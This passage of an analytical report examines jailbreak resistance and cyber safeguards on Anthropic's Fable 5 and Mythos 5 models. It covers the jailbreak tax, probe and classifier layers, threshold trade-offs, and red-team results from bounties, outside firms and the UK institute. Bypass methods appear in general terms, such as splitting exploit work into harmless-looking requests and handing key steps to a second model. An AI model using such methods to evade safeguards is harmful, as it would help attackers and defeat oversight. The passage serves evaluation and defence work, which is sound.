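Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Its main published security score comes from CVE Rediscovery, which tests whether a model can find 1,829 vulnerabilities that are already public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. On another test, CyScenarioBench, the three models scored 76.3%, 61.7% and 67.6%. Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1, the Mythos model from two months earlier, on both tests, so an attacker might get less from jailbreaking an older Mythos-class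 model than from using Opus 5.5 without safeguards.

Comparisons with rivals are harder. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but this doesn't show that it is weaker, because each company's score is based on a different set of tasks. In ExploitBench, where Anthropic tested every model with the same set-up, GPT-5.5 earned 4.44 flags, somewhat fewer than Opus 4.8. The lead over other developers may not last long. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a rival that had come close by October.

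The November results also suggest that models may differ more at finding flaws than tests on published vulnerabilities show. On those tests, Mythos 5.2 is only about a tenth better than Opus 5.5. But *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 when his team scanned Firefox. Earlier scans had already removed the easier bugs, leaving subtler ones. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

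Both statements come from organisations that Anthropic chose to cite, and neither gives much detail, but they make sense. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, and CVE Rediscovery uses flaws that people have already found. Neither benchmark can show how models compare on undiscovered flaws, which attackers would most like to have. A jailbreak that unblocks only the search for new vulnerabilities could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the CyberGym scores suggest.

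The capability gap between Fable and its fallback model, which is the gap that matters to an attacker, has probably grown since June. Fable has improved twice in that time, but according to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

### The jailbreak tax

Every score so far comes from a model whose safeguards Anthropic had switched off. An attacker has to get past safeguards that are on, and the way he does it may make the model's answers worse. The jailbreak tax is the loss of ability a model shows when it answers under a jailbreak. Researchers usually state it as a share of the normal score:

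loss = 1 − (score under the jailbreak ÷ normal score)

Nikolić and colleagues, who set out this measure in 2025, found that the loss ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to over 90% for others. If large losses were typical, a jailbroken frontier model would perform like a much weaker one, which would be some comfort to developers.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still holds for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and gave the models five sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

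Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%. The main reason seems to be that many jailbreaks make a request harder to understand. A weak model often can't work out the question, while a strong one can and then answers nearly as well as usual.

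Opus 4.6's losses varied widely across the five question sets. It lost about 25% on the set of long problems about cloning DNA, but less than 7% on each of the other four, including one where it lost nothing. The loss also depends on how much the model thinks. At its ordinary thinking setting, Opus 4.6's scores work out to an average loss of about 11%.

Some attacks reduce performance even less. The strongest one in the study, an automated attack, lowered the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. They work at Anthropic, which would benefit if the tax were large, so the finding is hard to attribute to the company's interests.

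The conclusion probably also applies to Fable 5's answers to single questions, because its underlying model is stronger than Opus 4.6 and the loss shrank as models improved. But the study tested only one company's models, and its questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, none of them about computer security. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

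### Does a small tax stay small in long security work?

Building an exploit is a long task, and ExploitBench allowed a model up to 300 turns on one vulnerability. Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on work like this than on short answers. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the question set that needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on the set that needs the least. Five question sets are too few to establish a rule, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

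They also ran a preliminary test on agentic biology tasks, in which a model works through many steps, uses tools and hands parts of the job to other copies of itself. The model was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of its normal score, compared with 8% to 15% on the question sets. The loss on the agentic tasks ranged from 1.7% under the mildest jailbreak to 75.6% under the worst.

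The 40% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. The researchers adapted their jailbreaks from ones made for single questions, so an attacker who designed one for long tasks might lose less. But their model didn't keep its work hidden throughout, and a real monitoring system would have spotted and stopped many of the runs. An attacker who had to hide everything might lose more.

A jailbreak that slightly weakens a model could matter more on longer tasks, because small losses at each step compound. If a jailbreak makes a model 2% less likely to succeed at each step, and a single failure ends the task, the chance of finishing the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" falls by almost half. With a 7.7% loss at each step, it falls by more than 90%.

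In security work, a failed step rarely ends the task, because the model can quickly check whether a program crashed or an exploit copied the secret file, and try again if it didn't. Many biology tasks offer no such quick check. The loss in exploit building may well be below 40% for this reason, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

The loss would matter if it left Mythos 5 no better than Opus 4.8. The table shows how much of its score Mythos 5 would have to lose on each test for that to happen.

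| Test | Loss that would cancel Mythos 5's lead |
|---|---|
| CyberGym, described flaw | 7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 23% |
| OSS-Fuzz, write primitive or better | 44% |
| ExploitBench, average flags | 48% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 90% |

If a jailbreak reduced Mythos 5's performance by 7.7%, the average loss for Opus 4.6 on single questions, Mythos 5 would lose its lead over Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws. An attacker who wanted only that would do as well with Opus 4.8, assuming it answers without a jailbreak. A 40% loss would also eliminate the lead at causing crashes and most of the lead at getting a write primitive. But even then, Mythos 5 would produce a working exploit in about 53% of attempts on the Firefox test, six times the rate of Opus 4.8. The loss therefore offers little protection on the task where Mythos 5 is furthest ahead, unless it is far larger for security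 work than any average found elsewhere.

A jailbreak can also fail partway through a task. Anthropic reports that when the UK institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, its red-teamers soon got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

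## How do the safeguards work, and why do they misjudge some requests?

A request to Fable 5 passes through several layers of safeguards, any of which can let a dangerous request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Anthropic doesn't expect any single layer to stop every attack and relies on the combination to make misuse difficult.

### One request, step by step

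Suppose the maintainer of the photo program in the earlier example gives Fable 5 the program's code, explains that some pictures crash it, and asks the model to find and fix the fault.

The first safeguard is the model's training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. When Anthropic tested the model without its other safeguards, the model declined only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Those requests covered 16 policy areas, so the figure isn't specific to security, but it suggests that most false positives come from the later safeguards.

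*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two general explanations for why jailbreaks work against refusal training. First, developers train a model towards several aims at once, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and some requests bring those aims into conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of situations than the training that gives the model its abilities, so the model can do some things it never learned to refuse. The later work by Jain and colleagues fits the second explanation, because an ability that refusal training has only suppressed can reappear in situations that training didn't cover.

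Anthropic therefore adds two checks that don't depend on the model refusing. While Fable 5 works on the maintainer's request, a probe examines its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a small classifier trained to recognise signs of cyberattack work in those numbers. It screens all traffic, including conversations unrelated to security, which takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

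The probe passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The second classifier can't catch what the probe misses, so the probe needs to flag broadly, and the second classifier then clears the harmless cases. Similar classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of rival frontier models.

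The classifiers also learn from examples, so they can have the second weakness that Wei and colleagues described. An attack unlike anything in their training data may get through. To reduce that risk, Anthropic started with forbidden exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. Automated attackers then supplied more examples over several rounds. Anthropic gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

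In long tasks, the safeguards may block a request late. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The early turns of such a task can look like ordinary programming, and blocking the conversation later doesn't take back any help the model has already given.

If the system blocks the maintainer's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, and the maintainer sees a notice. Developers who use the model's programming interface must set up this fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November version. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes live filters on those models that block both malicious and high-risk security work, so Opus 4.8 may also block a request for an exploit.

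The fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, since the maintainer still gets an answer from a capable model. But it can also obscure which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside evaluators whose science questions triggered the cybersecurity or biology safeguards, which switched them to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The service recorded these switches in a separate log, so someone who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

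### Looking back over 30 days

The last layer of safeguards works after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An espionage campaign, for example, may consist of steps that each look ordinary.

Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't change records every access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic says it won't train new models on the conversations but will use them to find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives.

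Many business customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have stored the test's secret questions.

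In September, after talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention. This exception, which still applied to Fable 5.2 in November, is meant to last until Anthropic finishes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, Anthropic can't search those customers' past traffic for patterns and has to rely on the safeguards that act during the conversation.

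### What the classifiers are supposed to block

Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building an exploit for an authorised security test | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
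| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

Some prohibited work is useful to defenders. Security teams regularly practise getting past antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks help with it because attackers use the same techniques and can do great harm with them. Small differences in a task can also move it from one end of the scale to the other. Taking malware apart to see how it works is classed as benign, but debugging it is prohibited, even though both involve close study of the same code.

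The search for vulnerabilities is the hardest to classify, because under the rule for Fable 5 its category depends on whether other widely available models could easily find the same flaw. If they could, an attacker gains little from using Fable 5, while a defender can use the finding to repair the program. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, an attacker learns something that no other model could have provided.

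The rule makes sense, but a classifier can't apply it directly. When the maintainer asks what is wrong with the photo program, nobody yet knows what the flaw is or which models could find it. The right answer also changes whenever a developer releases a better model. The classifiers therefore have to estimate the answer from how the request looks, and Anthropic set them to block many searches that the rule would allow.

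By September, Anthropic had changed the rule. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which computers run programs. Anthropic considers work on binaries more typical of attackers, who often don't have the source code. The new rule is much easier to apply because the classifiers can usually tell source code from a binary by looking at the request.

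It is also more permissive. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for source-code flaws that no other model could find, which Fable 5 was supposed to keep from the public. The idea that attackers lack the source code doesn't hold for open-source software such as Firefox or FFmpeg, which anyone can download and read. The rule also stops some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a device whose maker keeps the source code secret. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

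The September policy also permits Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, though it still forbids exploits.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a conversation looks, and its developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. Some harmless requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones, so any threshold will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked.

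The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which make a request look safer to the classifiers than it is. If the threshold were right at the edge of the dangerous requests, a slight disguise could get one of them through. With a wide margin, the same disguise may only unblock a request that was probably harmless. Anthropic classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

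A wider margin blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and the classifier Anthropic added after Amazon's report further increased false positives. Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin because it is more capable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

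At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this counts every fallback, including correct ones, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But the figure averages over all users, many of whom never ask about security, and people who work in security will see far more blocks. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early tests Fable 5 passed routine incident response, which Anthropic lists as benign, and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. One person's first impressions are limited evidence, but they are consistent with a margin this wide.

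In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi defends the trade-off, arguing that the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was having only Opus, because Anthropic would not have released the model without broad safeguards. This is a good argument for most users, but it is weaker for someone who works on security all day and gets Opus 4.8 most of the time.

### What happens when the threshold moves

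In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 990 hostile requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the 50,940 blocked requests are hostile.

The reason is the base rate, the proportion of all requests that are hostile. Harmless requests outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, so even a low error rate produces far more false positives than there are attacks to catch. As a formula:

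hostile share of blocks = (hostile requests × catch rate) ÷ (hostile requests × catch rate + harmless requests × false-positive rate)

If 10,000 of the requests came from attackers, the same classifier would block 9,900 hostile requests and 49,500 harmless ones, and one block in six would be correct. Because this share depends on how common attacks are, even when the classifier is no better, a developer needs to know how common they are before using it to judge a classifier.

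The next table keeps the original 1,000 attackers and moves the threshold. The rates are also invented.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Hostile share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Middle | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 20% | 1 | 199,800 | 0.5% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 90 more attacks and blocks 444 more harmless requests for each one. Moving from the middle to the strict setting stops only 9 more attacks and blocks 16,650 more harmless requests for each one. Whether the strict setting is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do and how much worse the fallback model's answers are. A developer that fears a single very harmful answer may reasonably choose the strict setting, even though nearly all the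 requests it blocks are harmless.

The example treats each request as a single attempt, but a determined attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Because attackers can retry, Anthropic wants to look at many requests together, since 99 blocked attempts from one account are much more suspicious than one.

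Moving the threshold always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that is better at telling the two groups apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build one. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, with experts helping to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much more it misses.

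If retraining removed 85% of the false positives in the invented example and the classifier still caught 990 attacks, it would block about 7,500 harmless requests instead of 49,950. That would be a large improvement for users, but about 88% of the blocked requests would still be harmless.

### Why the text doesn't show who is asking

Retraining can't remove every error, because requests often lack the information needed to judge them correctly. The maintainer of the photo program and an attacker who has downloaded it could send the same code with the same question.

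Asking only for a repair doesn't separate them either, because the model has to recognise the flaw to repair it, as Moussouris pointed out. Even without an explanation, the corrected code gives a strong hint of what was wrong. A good test of the repair includes a picture that used to crash the program, and an attacker would start from the same picture. A classifier that blocked all of this would block the repair too.

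Users can explain who they are, but anyone can claim to have permission. Giving such claims much weight would encourage attackers to lie, but ignoring them would mean that honest testers gain nothing by explaining themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

The same problem makes false positives hard to count. To test Fable 5.1 on defensive work, Anthropic took a sample of security traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. But the language model's labels were also based only on the text, so some of the sessions it labeled defensive may have come from attackers who sounded like defenders.

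Anthropic's main answer is to check users' identity separately from their requests. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for approved users of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply, but may have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. The second allows exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional accreditation or, for in-house teams, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The third is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

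In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval a few days after registering, under an earlier version of the programme. Anthropic now aims to decide on the first level within two days and the second within two weeks, though high demand has slowed decisions on the second.

Verification gives Anthropic much better evidence about the user than a chat message does, but it doesn't establish what each request is for. An approved tester could still attack a system without permission, and a thief could use an approved account. Willing reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved stolen business credentials. The programme therefore requires multi-factor authentication, and from December 15, 2026 even the first level will stop accepting long-lived access keys. Classifiers continue to check approved users' requests,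 and Anthropic warns that they will sometimes block work that the user has permission to do.

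## How hard are the safeguards to break?

In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It never claimed they were unbreakable, so the tests before launch mostly measured how much time and skill a bypass takes.

For most of these tests, Anthropic wrote a set of attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. The tasks range from a few steps to many. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, so if Fable 5 failed, the likely reason was its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

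Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. The others were done by the UK AI Security Institute, an unnamed partner, and the companies Gray Swan (which organises red-teaming competitions), Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE. Many of the testers attacked a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The safeguards can't be identical because the first classifier, a probe, reads the activations of one particular model. For the public bounty, Anthropic used the same second classifier as Fable 5 and trained a new probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data as Fable 5's probe.

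| Tester | What they attacked | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty with Gray Swan | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts by June 5, 2026, or roughly 1,000 hours |
| Private bounty with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 and older models | Up to 400 turns in each run |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days |
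| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Five days on one attack, about five on another |
| 10a Labs | Probably the stand-in | About 20 hours on one task |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Not stated |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks |

### The bounties

Nobody in the public bounty found a universal jailbreak. Participants found two narrower ones, each of which worked only because the participant had tailored it to a specific task. Both were for simpler tasks that defenders might also need to do.

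The 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they sound. If they took about 1,000 hours in total, the average attempt took 36 seconds. Some participants may have worked long and carefully, but most attempts must have been quick.

The private bounty, where participants attacked Fable 5 itself, produced no successful jailbreak. People found it so difficult that Anthropic began paying red-teamers by the hour to keep them engaged. Far fewer people took part than in the public bounty, because Anthropic had to verify each participant and the competition was short.

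The rules also made both competitions harder than a real attack. Participants couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. They could use other tools and models, but the model under test had to do all the key intellectual work, which a real attacker could divide between models.

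### The automated attacker

Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, tried to get another model to complete one of the shorter attack tasks. Unlike bounty participants, it ran at machine speed and could go back or start again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5.

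Better resistance to jailbreaks accounts for only part of this large drop. Fable 5's wider safety margin alone would lower the attacker's score on a set of simple, partly dual-use tasks. The test can't show how much each contributes.

SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that the tasks are mostly simple and don't represent real attacks. Some only require encrypting files on a remote server. This makes the remaining 5% less worrying, but it also makes the other 95% weak evidence about harder work. Anthropic also said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

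### The outside companies

Trajectory Labs found the most serious bypass, which used custom software and many attempts to get the stand-in to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. Its testers had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. They also used jailbreaks to complete several simpler tasks, but those jailbreaks didn't work on other tasks. They got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer work with a published attack technique, but they found no universal jailbreak.

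The Firefox result is worrying because the model behind Fable 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at writing Firefox exploits, so the same attack on Fable 5 could have given the attacker much more help. Nobody has reported whether the attack would have worked on Fable 5, which uses a different probe that might have stopped it.

The other companies had less success. 10a Labs tried established jailbreaks on a ransomware task and failed. Its testers noticed that the classifiers reacted to risky words and also detected the overall operation once enough of its parts had appeared. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks. The unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, with or without a jailbreak.

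0DIN, a bounty programme for AI jailbreaks, tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June shutdown interrupted its work on Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. Some techniques developed for other models worked on Fable 5 within days of its release, though the counts don't measure how useful the answers were to an attacker.

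Developers can fairly easily pass tests that use known jailbreaks, because they can train their classifiers on them. But skilled attackers study how a system responds and adjust their attacks, as the UK institute's red-teamers did.

### The UK institute's findings

The institute attacked Fable 5 with manual and automated methods, helped by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive security, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row, but the red-teamers couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task.

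These findings deserve more weight than the bounty results because the institute's staff specialise in this work, tested the real safeguards, and chose their own methods. Anthropic also published the institute's conclusions, including the unfavourable ones, in the institute's own words.

The findings are consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, many of which are long, and the institute's definition also requires help over many exchanges. The institute's jailbreak covered several subjects but worked reliably only for short answers, so it met neither definition. It also wouldn't have counted as a success in the bounties, which required participants to complete a whole task.

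Still, these findings suggest the safeguards are weaker than "no universal jailbreak" implies. Reliable answers to single questions could be enough for an experienced attacker who needs help with only one or two hard steps, while a beginner who needs the model to run the whole attack would get much less help from them.

The institute's red-teamers were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched, in ways they thought might make it work on long tasks. They had spent two to three days on it, and Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for only "several days". Anthropic's September account of its safeguard tests doesn't include the outcome of this attempt.

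### From minutes to days

The institute's earlier reports show that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours as developers improved their safeguards. In 2026, the experts needed roughly six hours to find one for an OpenAI model. They still had not found one for Fable 5 after more than two days.

The institute specifically warns against comparisons such as concluding that Fable 5 is many times harder to break than the OpenAI model. It had little time, and it had to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks, which it had not tested in this way before, so some of the two days went into building a new kind of test. A team that started with those tools might break the safeguards much faster.

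If the whole increase is real, needing a few days of expert work would stop nearly everyone who misuses a model casually. But a well-funded criminal group or an intelligence service could do that much work many times over, and once they had a universal jailbreak, they could keep using it until Anthropic noticed.

### The American verdict

CAISI judged the safeguards more favourably than the UK institute did. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers called them "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the June repair.

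CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the export controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But it doesn't seem to have published its tests. Without knowing which tasks its researchers tried, how long they worked or how often they succeeded, we can't tell what they meant by "strong". They may have meant that the safeguards were much better than other companies', which would be consistent with the UK institute's results. Those results are less favorable to Anthropic but more useful, because the institute explained what it had achieved and what its test couldn't show.

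### What failed attacks can prove

When testers fail to find a jailbreak, they learn that it is hard to find, but not that it doesn't exist. A simple calculation shows how much room is left. Suppose that each of the 2,000 submissions to the private bounty had the same independent chance of success, *p*. The probability that all of them would fail is then

(1 − p)^2,000

At the usual 95% confidence level, the bounty rules out success rates above about 0.15%, or one in 670 attempts, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.15%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

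This calculation leaves out two effects. Attempts by less skilled people are little evidence of what an expert could do, so the bounty rules out even less than the calculation suggests. But Anthropic's monitoring might stop a real attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

A safeguard's good record can end quickly, as it did for an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers, which blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that red-teamers had attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version for a week that February. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and one team passed all eight levels with a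 single universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the second result doesn't necessarily contradict the first. But only one team among hundreds of participants had to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards to fail, and Fable 5 has far more users.

### After the launch

Days after the release, a hacker known for attacking AI models claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle, partly because Opus 4.8 may answer a blocked request instead, and partly because an answer can contain a lot about hacking without giving much practical help.

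For Fable 5's return on July 1, Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). None of the tests before launch included this classifier, so Fable 5 may now be somewhat harder to break than it was in those tests, at least with similar techniques.

Anthropic also launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws, alongside its draft scheme for grading jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that security researchers would be able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. No results appear to be public yet. That may reflect confidentiality more than a lack of findings, because Anthropic requires everyone in its general model safety bounty, which also uses HackerOne, to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If the same rule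 applies to the Fable programme, the public will hear about a serious jailbreak only if Anthropic announces it.

### Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 in tests with its automated attacker. This comparison is sound because Anthropic reran the test on the older model. The scores can't be compared with the 5% from June, though, because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and improved the detection of cheating. The new tasks also seem more serious. They include stealing data in bulk, exploiting well-known flaws in real software and making a program copy itself to other machines.

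Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, trying to get exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers did report 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic judged one of them to be permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking requests that Anthropic's policy allows.

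Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but a second, less capable model had to supply the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved about the same without Fable 5.1. That is plausible for famous flaws with extensive public documentation, but Anthropic reports no test in which the weaker model worked alone, so we can't tell how much Fable 5.1 contributed. The results also show why the June bounty rule mattered, since relying on a second model for the key steps would have broken it.

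10a Labs sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on tasks it had written independently. In 24 scenarios with known vulnerabilities, the attacker never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1. It did get the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that triggered them, both of which the September policy allows. The attacker also tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded with two of the dual-use ones.

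The automated attacker's low success rate, two answers out of 200, can't be compared directly with the UK institute's success within hours in June, because the attacker used a fixed set of strategies, while a team of experts can invent new ones. Anthropic names no government body among the testers of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, so it is unclear whether the institute's red-teamers would now need longer.

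Anthropic's summary of the evidence also changed. In June, it stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Anthropic's example of critical severity is a jailbreak that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that only experts could find might not qualify, so the September statement rules out less than the June one.

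Few tests of these models have been fully independent of Anthropic. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The request set is much larger than Gray Swan's, and the same judges assessed all three models. However, the requests cover ten categories of harm, so an overall success rate wouldn't show how well the cybersecurity safeguards hold.

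### Fable 5.2 and later government tests

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its cybersecurity safeguards as strong. The results for Fable 5.1 are only a rough guide to the new model, because any change to the model or its classifiers can fix old weaknesses or introduce new ones. The UK institute also helped test this release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists the institute's work under the system card's alignment assessment, which covers how the model behaves, not how well its safeguards resist attack.

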